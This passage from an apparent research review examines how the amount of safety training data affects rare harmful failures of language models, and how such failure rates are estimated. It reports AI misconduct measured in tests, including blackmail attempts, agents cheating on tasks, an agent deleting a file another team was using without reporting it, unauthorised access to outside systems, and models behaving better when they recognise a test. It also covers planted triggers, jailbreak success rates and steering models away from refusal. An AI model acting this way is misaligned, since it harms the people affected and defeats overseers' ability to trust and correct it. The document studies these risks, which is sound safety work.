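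Success can also depend on the training setup. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach models that unsafe behaviour belongs only in prompts with a special marker. They then trained the models on harmful advice with the marker present and tested them without it. This reduced harmful advice from 49% to 21% in a 120-billion-parameter model, but did not reliably help models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Telling the model during training to give bad advice worked better than using the marker.

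Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, tracked the loss through each stage in a 120-billion-parameter model that had read documents about a constitution. The table shows the percentage of the time that this model and a version that had read only general text attempted blackmail in a test.

| Stage | Constitution documents | General text |
|---|---|---|
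| Before fine-tuning | 0 | 19 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31.5 | 37 |
| After reinforcement learning | 32.5 | 45 |

With 400 samples per model, the gap after supervised fine-tuning could be due to chance, but the gap after reinforcement learning is too large for that. So some of the benefit survived, but post-training made blackmail far more common in both versions.

Nutter and colleagues then calculated how reading the documents had changed the model's weights before fine-tuning, and added that change to the finished general-text model. Blackmail fell to 1.2% in the version with supervised fine-tuning and 0.2% in the version with reinforcement learning. The same documents thus worked much better when no later training could weaken their effect. The team did not train the combined model further, so it is unknown whether the improvement would last.

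## Why might rare situations need ever more coverage?

In the shipping experiment, the models often failed to follow charter rules that their fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. Real use involves far more kinds of situation than that charter has rules, and most of those situations are rare. If a model has to train on each kind before it can handle it, the value of more data depends on how common the missing situations are. A simple theory built on this idea produces a power law like the one for pretraining, and suggests why the last few failures can take so much data to remove.

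### How a long tail produces a power law

Suppose that every request belongs to one of many distinct situations, and that a model handles a situation correctly once its training data has included it. Situation k has probability p_k. After n random examples, the data still lacks it with probability (1 − p_k)^n, and the next request involves it with probability p_k. Adding up all the situations gives the expected share of requests that the training data has not covered:

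unseen share = Σ p_k · (1 − p_k)^n

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed this formula while looking for the simplest model that could explain scaling laws. He ranked the situations from most to least common and assumed that their probabilities fall as a power of rank:

p_k ∝ k^−(1+a)

The number a is positive, and the smaller it is, the larger the share of the total that rare situations make up. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern, and their value of a is close to zero.

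After n examples, the data will probably include the situations with probabilities well above 1/n and lack most of those well below it. The boundary is at the rank K where K^−(1+a) is proportional to 1/n, so K grows as n^(1/(1+a)). The combined probability of all the situations beyond rank K falls as K^−a. Substituting for K gives

unseen share ∝ n^(−a/(1+a))

With a = 1, the exponent is 0.5, and the unseen share is about 6.9% after 100 examples, 0.69% after 10,000 and 0.069% after a million. The refitted pretraining exponent of 0.366 corresponds to a ≈ 0.58. The exponent stays below 1 however large a is.

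Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) derived the same exponent for skills in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assumed that a network needs a certain number of examples, rather than just one, to learn each skill, which multiplies the amount of data required but leaves the exponent unchanged. They tested this by training small networks on 500 artificial puzzles, some much more common than others. The average error fell smoothly as a power law, but performance on each puzzle improved fairly suddenly once there was enough data. A smooth average can therefore hide situations in which a model has not improved at all.

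The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped a small model's predictions by apparent skill and found that group size fell with rank at a slope of about 1.24. Their theory predicted 1.08, a difference within the margin of error of at least 0.2. The theory also predicts that if the exponent for model size is a, the exponent for data is a/(1+a). Kaplan's team measured 0.076 for model size, which implies 0.071 for data, somewhat below the 0.095 they measured. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the data exponent a/(1+a) only under some conditions, while under others the error depends on how well the network can approximate the data in general.

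Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning. Its learner memorises situations and never generalises from one to another, whereas a language model that has learned to refuse one request for a weapon will often refuse other such requests. How far the theory applies to safety data depends largely on how much language models generalise in this way.

### Finite lists and shared rules

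If there are only m situations, all equally likely, the unseen share after n examples is

(1 − 1/m)^n ≈ e^(−n/m)

This exponential decline is much faster than any power law once n is well above m. A developer can then cover all the situations, because each needs only a few examples on average.

Rare situations need even less coverage when they share rules with other situations. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes networks that learn from data built by nested rules, much as grammar builds sentences from phrases. When the rules are equally common, the network learns all of them once the training set passes a certain size, and its performance jumps. A rare situation covered by those rules then needs no examples of its own.

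The table shows the share of requests a model would get wrong in each case. The long tail has a = 1, the finite list has 1,000 situations, and the single rule takes 500 examples to learn.

| Examples | Long tail | Finite list | One shared rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9% | 90% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 37% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0.22% | Almost 0% | 0% |

Rare situations look easiest to cover at 100 examples and hardest at 10,000. Early results are good because a few common situations make up most requests, so rapid progress with a small dataset is weak evidence of how much more data is needed to fix the remaining failures.

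Some of the experiments on safety data resemble the shared rule. In one, the planted trigger phrase began to work at somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. In another, the ten examples made a reasoning model refuse most harmful requests.

Li and colleagues compared small and large safety datasets, and their results look more like what a limited set of harm types would produce than a long tail. They trained a Llama-based model on 600 to 1,800 examples from TRIDENT-Edge. Its unsafe rate fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1.00% with 1,000, then only to 0.70% with 1,600, and stayed there with 1,800. Over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%. The first drop in the unsafe rate corresponds to an exponent of about 2, steeper than the long-tail formula allows. The remaining 0.70% unsafe rate could come from failures that the dataset does not cover.

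The image experiment, with an exponent of roughly 0.36, is closer to a long tail. The rules of the invented programming language, which models used less and less when fine-tuning examples omitted them, are also closer to a long tail. One behaviour can combine these patterns. For example, refusing might be a single rule while the borderline cases form a long tail.

### What it costs to remove the last failures

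If failures fall as n^−b, making them F times rarer takes F^(1/b) times as much data. The table gives the multiplier for three exponents.

| Exponent | 10 times fewer failures | 100 times fewer | 1,000 times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.36 | 600 | 360,000 | About 200 million |

At an exponent of 0.36, a thousandfold reduction from the end of the image experiment would require about 11 trillion examples, which is nearly twice the number of tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining data and more than any developer will collect. If there were only 1,000 situations, all equally likely, the same reduction would take only about 6,900 more examples.

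The number of random examples needed to cover a single rare situation does not depend on the shape of the tail. A situation that occurs once in a million requests is absent from 100,000 random examples with probability (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. A developer would need about 3 million random examples for a 95% chance of including it at least once. If the model needed 250 examples of it, as with the planted trigger, the developer would have to collect about 250 million random examples. Yet a service with 100 million requests a day would receive about 100 requests involving that situation daily.

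Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the main difficulty with dangerous events on the road is that each one is rare, and that it does not matter much whether they form a long tail. They are right that any particular danger is hard to find, but the shape of the tail still determines how quickly the total failure rate falls.

Liu and Feng add that a rare event can have little effect on training even when the data includes it. Each training update averages over a batch of examples. If only one example in a million carries information about a danger, the others mostly add random variation to the update. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that removing this variation would make the update's variance at least a million times smaller. Imbalances in driving data often exceed a million to one, while the usual rebalancing methods can handle less than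 a thousand to one. The problem also gets harder as vehicles become safer, because they produce fewer failures to learn from.

### Why average error can be a poor guide to risk

An average failure rate gives every failure the same weight. Expected harm also depends on how bad each failure is:

failure rate = Σ p_k · f_k

expected harm = Σ p_k · f_k · h_k

Here f_k is the probability that the model fails in situation k, and h_k is the harm if it does. Suppose a model makes a minor mistake on 1% of requests, each causing 1 unit of harm, and a disastrous mistake on one request in a million, each causing a million units. The minor mistakes contribute 0.01 units of expected harm per request and the disasters contribute 1. Fixing every minor mistake would lower the failure rate by 99.99% but expected harm by only 1%.

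If rarer situations also tend to be more harmful, random data becomes even less effective. Suppose that harm grows with rank as k^c, with c smaller than a. The same derivation as before then gives

expected harm ∝ n^(−(a−c)/(1+a))

With a = 1 and c = 0.5, the exponent for harm is 0.25, half the exponent for failures. Reducing failures a thousandfold would take a million times more data, while reducing harm by the same factor would take a trillion times more. As c approaches a, additional random examples hardly reduce expected harm.

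Nobody has measured c for language models, and it could be negative, in which case the common failures would matter most. But average error is a poor measure of dangers such as help with a biological weapon, because very few users ask for it.

### Estimating what the data has missed

A developer does not know the true probabilities, but a sample contains evidence about what it has missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Their solution, the Good-Turing estimate, is

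unseen share ≈ (number of situations that appear exactly once) / n

If 10,000 random requests include 300 situations that each appear only once, about 3% of future requests will probably involve a situation not in the sample.

The estimate works because situation k appears exactly once in n examples with probability n · p_k · (1 − p_k)^(n−1). Adding these probabilities over all situations and dividing by n gives Hutter's formula for the unseen share, with n − 1 in place of n. The reasoning does not assume a long tail or any other particular distribution.

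The estimate is good at detecting large gaps in coverage. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its average squared error with n examples is at most about 0.62/n, so the typical error is no more than about 0.8 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 0.08 points with a million. The unseen share also varies little between samples. A bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that, with 100,000 examples, the chance that the unseen share exceeds its expected value by more than one percentage point is less than 1 in 20,000. These guarantees are much too loose to rule out a one-in-a-million danger.

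To apply the estimate to safety data, researchers must also decide which requests count as the same situation. Broad categories, such as a single category for all requests about poison, make the data seem to cover nearly everything, while counting every new wording as a new situation makes it seem to cover almost nothing. The sample must also come from real use, because attacks written by hired testers can only show what else those testers would likely try. Even a good estimate doesn't measure how harmful the missing situations are.

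### Searching for failures

Developers do not have to wait for rare situations to turn up. They can look for inputs on which a model fails and train on those, a method called adversarial training. If the search produces situation k with probability q_k, the expected unseen share becomes

Σ p_k · (1 − q_k)^n

How much a situation matters still depends on p_k, its frequency in real use, but the chance that the training data includes it now depends on q_k, its frequency in the examples the search produces. Suppose a search makes a one-in-a-million situation come up once in a thousand examples. The chance that 10,000 examples don't include it falls from 99% to about 0.005%. But if the search never produces a situation, q_k is zero, and no number of examples will cover it.

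Deliberately searching for failures makes them far more common in the dataset than in use, so counting them does not give the real failure rate. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* corrects for this by weighting each test result by the scenario's probability in real driving divided by its probability in the test. A crash in a scenario that the testers made 1,000 times more common then counts as a thousandth of a crash. This requires knowing both probabilities, which is difficult for open-ended conversation.

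*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to apply deliberate search to language models. The team, at Redwood Research, defined high-stakes reliability as avoiding even one catastrophic failure in deployment. They used injury to a fictional character as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. One model suggested story continuations, and a classifier had to block any that introduced an injury.

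Contractors first wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, and GPT-3 paraphrased them to make more examples. The contractors then wrote more with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The final training set contained 18,910 of these examples, 11% of the total. The team removed the same number of ordinary examples, so the training sets being compared were the same size.

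After this training, contractors using the tool took an average of 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13. Without the tool, they took 44 minutes, up from 20. On ordinary stories, the classifiers missed only 2 or 3 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training. A random test of 100,000 continuations showed no benefit because there were almost no failures left to find. The low miss rate also depended on a strict threshold, which blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations.

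The searches did not eliminate failures. Most of the examples that fooled the final classifier would also have fooled the earlier ones, so they were mainly old weaknesses that previous rounds had missed. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they tried other tactics and found more blatant injuries than the contractors had. Both results are to be expected if each search covers only part of a long tail. However, the classifier had only 304 million parameters, and a modern model would recognize many of the indirect descriptions it missed.

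### Do larger models need fewer examples?

If larger models generalise better, each example may cover more situations. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested this mainly on classifiers with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, built from Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. The attacks added short strings to an input to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On a spam-detection task, increasing a model's size more than 50-fold made the attack succeed more often.

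Adversarial training helped at every model size. In each round, the team added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness.

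*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used the published spam results to estimate both trends for models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. The number of examples needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10% fell as N^−0.42, where N is the number of parameters, while the computing power needed grew as N^0.60. A model ten times larger would therefore need 62% fewer examples but about four times as much computing power. Pretraining computing power for these models grew in proportion to N, so adversarial training took a smaller share of the total as models grew. The training recipe also changed with model size, which may have affected both exponents.

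All the models had trained against attack strings at the end of the input. When Howe and colleagues moved the string slightly earlier, the large models kept most of their robustness and the small ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model resisted reliably. Larger models could therefore apply each example to a wider range of similar situations, but they still needed examples of very different ones.

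An attacker can also keep searching. At every model size in the spam experiment, doubling the defender's computing power forced the attacker to use more, but less than twice as much, to keep the same success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* that safety training made harmful responses less likely at the start but did not slow the rise in their likelihood as prompts grew longer.

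In another experiment, Canale planted a hidden behaviour in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. When the training data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour. General safety training without the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. Fixing a failure may take very little data once a developer knows about it, which makes finding the failure much of the work.

Results for one kind of failure may also not apply to others. Canale treats the total effort of making a model safe as a sum of power laws, one for each risk, and proves that the risk with the largest exponent eventually dominates. Suppose one risk takes 100 units of effort for a small model and grows as N^0.5, where N is model size, while another takes 1 unit and grows as N^1.1. For a model 10,000 times larger, the first takes 10,000 units and the second about 25,000. A developer who measured only the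 small model would have considered the second risk negligible.

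## Can testing show that a dangerous failure is rare enough?

By searching for failures, a developer learns what to fix, but not how often the remaining failures will occur in use. Before releasing a model, the developer needs at least an upper limit on that rate. The simplest evidence for such a limit is a long series of random tests with no failures.

### What a clean test proves

If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance that n independent random tests find no failure is

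(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

This chance is 5% when np = −log 0.05, or about 3. A developer who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The table applies it to a service that handles a billion requests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures in a billion requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
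| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Three million tests without a failure would be a very large safety evaluation, but they would show only that the failure rate is below about one in a million, at 95% confidence. That rate would still allow about 1,000 failures in a billion responses, which may be acceptable for rude answers but not for usable instructions for a biological weapon. A single failure in n tests would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

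Published evaluations are usually much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one that found no cases of a particular kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 1 in 930.

The rule also requires the tests to be independent. Suppose a developer reaches 3 million tests by sampling 1,000 responses to each of 3,000 prompts, and the model always fails on one prompt in 10,000. There is a 74% chance that the 3,000 prompts include none that cause the failure, so the developer would probably see no failures even though the failure rate is 100 times the limit given by the rule.

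Whoever judges the responses can also miss failures. If an automated judge catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute treats its measurements of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A developer can learn more from each query by sampling many responses to it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the share of responses that show a given behaviour. If a model refuses a query 999 times out of 1,000 and complies once, it would probably pass a single test, but the elicitation probability for compliance is 0.1%.

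If a service samples one response to each of n queries, the chance of at least one harmful response is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the queries' elicitation probabilities. The largest values often dominate this risk. If 9,999 queries each have a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful response and one query has a 10% chance, the total risk is about 10%, almost all of it from that query. Small risks can also add up, though. A million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each give a 63% chance of at least one harmful response.

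Jones and colleagues forecast the largest values from a much smaller set of queries. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−log p(n) = A · n^(−d)

where A and d are constants. Plotting log(−log p(n)) against log n then gives a straight line. The team fitted the line to the ten highest values in the test set and extended it to larger numbers of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, predicts a line of this kind for many distributions.

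Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 100,000. Between those points, −log p(n) falls from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 0.83. If it changes by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query would have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 15,000 among 10,000 queries, 1 in 3,000 among 100,000, and 1 in 780 among a million.

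To test this on misuse, the team had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, because they could compute it directly from the model without repeated sampling. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

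Across all the sizes and models tested, 72% of worst-query forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Forecasts were too low, making a model look safer than it is, in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, instead of just the riskiest ones, was too low in 72% of cases.

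The forecasts also worked fairly well for real responses. The team sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and predicted whether the worst query would get harmful information more than half the time. These predictions were right in 75% of cases.

All these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Data from past use can help match the two, but attackers change their queries when old ones stop working, and users find new uses for a model. The method could also miss a planted phrase that makes a model misbehave every time. If none of the 900 test queries contains the phrase, the ten highest values won't reveal the failure.

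Another concern is how far the method must extrapolate. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments up to 1,000 times the size of their test set, but going from 1,000 test queries to a service with a billion would mean extrapolating a millionfold. They expect the method to work at that scale because the line extends only a little further on logarithmic axes. Checking this would require a test set about as large as the deployment.

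### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

A model that refuses a harmful request once may still comply when sampled repeatedly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five chat models on 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak. The table compares the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer when the model wrote its most likely response with the percentage that got at least one harmful answer across 10,000 random samples.

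| Model | Most likely response | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The automated judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers as harmful. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge's error rate is lower than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but with so many samples even rare errors can distort the result.

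Drawing 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled from a version of the model that fails often, then corrected for having made failures more common:

estimated failure rate = average of h(x) · P(x) / Q(x)

Here x is a response from the unsafe version, and h(x) is 1 if the judge finds it harmful and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the probability of x under the original model, and Q(x) is its probability under the unsafe version. Both are available because a language model can compute the probability of any response. Tests of self-driving cars use the same correction.

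For example, suppose that half of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and that the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful response counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, which gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000. A developer sampling 500 responses from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

The team made the unsafe version by shifting the model's activations away from refusal, using the direction that Arditi and colleagues had identified. They kept it close to the original by blending the two models' predictions or switching back to the original model after the first few tokens. Using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, they matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, including for rates of around 1 in 10,000.

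They then used the method to measure how much a request's wording affects the chance of a harmful answer. They generated 25 paraphrases of each request that kept its meaning and did not try to get around the model's safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but the worst paraphrase raised it to 19%. A very low rate on one prompt is therefore poor evidence of how the model will respond when other people ask for the same thing in different words.

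The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester who can only send queries cannot use it. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions, with models that answer without reasoning first. An agent that works for hours can fail in many more ways, and its long outputs make the correction less stable, because P(x)/Q(x) is a product of one ratio per token.

### Three newer estimators

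Importance sampling works badly if the unsafe version of the model fails in different ways from the original. If the unsafe version never produces a certain kind of failure, the estimate misses that kind entirely, however often the original produces it. Three papers from autumn 2026 address this problem in different ways.

Reichherzer and colleagues studied models fine-tuned to write secure code. Their method, ALE, uses the change that fine-tuning made to the probability of each possible next token. Reversing this change recovers the model before fine-tuning, and going further in the same direction makes insecure code increasingly common. Over part of that range, the logarithm of the failure rate rises in a nearly straight line. ALE measures the failure rate and the slope at one point where failures are common, then extends the line back to estimate the rate in the fine-tuned model, where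 failures are rare.

In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. Each estimate used about 1,000 judged responses and a larger number of unjudged ones. The worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high. On one coding task, importance sampling from the same responses gave a rate about 77 times too low, because the altered model wrote none of the insecure programs that the original model wrote.

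In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of added weights to make a chosen event common, with a penalty that kept the altered model close to the original. They estimated rates as low as one in a billion. In GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, 128 samples were usually enough to get within a factor of about 16 of the true rate for events rarer than one in 10 million. Training for each event had first used another 38,400 samples.

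Most of those events were a particular word or word fragment appearing in the output. The team chose these events because it could calculate their true probabilities independently, but they are much simpler than a harmful plan. Training also requires a smooth score that rises as the model gets closer to the event, and such a score may be hard to build for deception or sabotage.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a rare failure occurs using only the original model. The method pauses many responses partway through and groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies responses in sparse groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts their weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. The estimate is correct on average however the groups are chosen, but poorly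 chosen groups make it very noisy.

In a small story-writing model, the best version of the method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling to estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000. Grouping the responses at random did worse than direct sampling, and 91% of those runs found no failures. Developers can also reuse the method's samples if they later broaden the definition of harm. When the team tested this, reused samples gave errors below 3% for the versions guided by the model's activations, compared with up to 61% for two importance-sampling methods.

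| Method | What it requires | Rarest events tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights and examples of safe and unsafe text | About 1 in 10,000 | Can miss failures that the unsafe version rarely writes |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | A few in 100,000 | The line may bend before it reaches the target |
| Yang and colleagues | Model weights, training for each event, and a smooth score | 1 in a billion | Tested on small models and simple events |
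| Liu and colleagues | Internal activations and a score for harm | About 1 in 100,000 | Small gains, and none without a good guide |

A developer also has to decide whether overestimating or underestimating a failure rate is worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimators on very small models. One that tended to overestimate rates did better than the others when underestimates carried a heavy penalty, but mostly did worse when both errors counted equally. For a catastrophic failure, an estimate ten times too high might delay a release, while an estimate ten times too low might lead to an unsafe release.

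The four methods in the table estimate how often a model fails on a known prompt, but they do not find prompts that nobody thought to test. A full estimate of deployment risk would combine them with a forecast over queries, such as the one by Jones and colleagues, and would depend on the forecast's assumption that future queries resemble past ones.

### What do current failure rates mean?

Some failures of current models are common enough to measure without any of these methods. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes its safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up shared storage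 deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

These figures are averages over scenarios that testers designed to make cheating possible. An average of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembles that one scenario would face a much higher risk than the average. The testers ran each variant five times, and five runs without cheating can only show that a model cheats on that variant less than 45% of the time.

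Gray Swan also measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with biological weapons. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is 2.9%. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company might block the account first, but a low rate per attempt offers little protection against a persistent attacker.

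Test conditions can also differ from normal use in ways that raise the failure rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. The 21% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often Claude would fail in ordinary conversations. The failures still mattered, because the actions affected real people and organisations.

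Even if a developer counts every failure, the failure rate depends on how many transcripts, and of what kind, the count is divided by. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An early scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the models might have had internet access. It found three of the cases, a rate of 1 in 47,000. A later scan covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found all four, a rate of 1 in 120 million.

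The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, although the models had not become any safer. All four cases came from tests built by one company, which had mistakenly connected the models to the internet while telling them they had no access. The larger scan is good evidence that such incidents were rare elsewhere in Anthropic's records, but its average rate would be a bad guide to what happens the next time someone makes the same mistake.

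Tests can also underestimate how often a model fails in real use, because the model may behave better when it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of blackmail in testing, for example, seems to be partly due to this. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimated failure rate more precise but wouldn't correct the bias.

Partly because of these problems, companies do not rely on failure rates alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low, partly because the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and partly because monitoring and other safeguards would probably catch serious misconduct. The report rates hidden misalignment that is both severe and pervasive as "very unlikely", but acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment limited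 to certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and drew only on the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but removed nothing.

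If risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, the argument that risk is low weakens as models become more capable. Developers would then need to show that training makes dangerous failures rare even in models capable of them.

### Measuring how safety data changes the tail

The most direct evidence would be a curve showing how the rate of rare failures changes with the amount of safety data. The refusal experiments vary the amount of data, but their benchmarks contain at most a few thousand requests, so the lowest failure rates they report are only upper limits. The rare-event studies can measure much lower rates, but they do not train the same model on different amounts of safety data.

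Reichherzer and colleagues come closest, because they counted failures at successive steps of fine-tuning on secure code.

| Coding task | Earlier step | Failure rate | Later step | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.4% | 6 | 0.11% |
| B | 6 | 0.72% | 8 | 0.009% |
| C | 7 | 0.39% | 10 | 0.012% |
| D | 8 | 2.9% | 10 | 0.019% |

Failure rates fell by a factor of 13 to 150 in two or three training steps, much faster than in the experiments on refusal data. But a training step is not a fixed number of new examples, and each rate measures one narrow mistake on one prompt. A model can stop making such a mistake by learning a single rule, whereas the failures developers fear most may arise in many different situations.

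The number of responses that must be judged is a major obstacle to plotting the full curve. Estimating a failure rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 observed failures, which means 100 million responses if the rate is one in a million. If the rate then fell with the pretraining exponent of 0.366, the same precision would take about 230 million responses after a tenfold increase in data and 540 million after a hundredfold increase. These three points would require about 870 million judged responses in total, and three points are too few to tell a power law from the alternatives.

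Importance sampling could make it practical to measure how a model's failure rate on a fixed set of prompts changes with the amount of safety data. A team could train copies of one model on, say, six amounts of that data and estimate each copy's failure rate on the same prompts. The team would also need prompts from situations that the safety data left out, because a model can come to fail a thousand times less often in the situations it trained on without improving in others.
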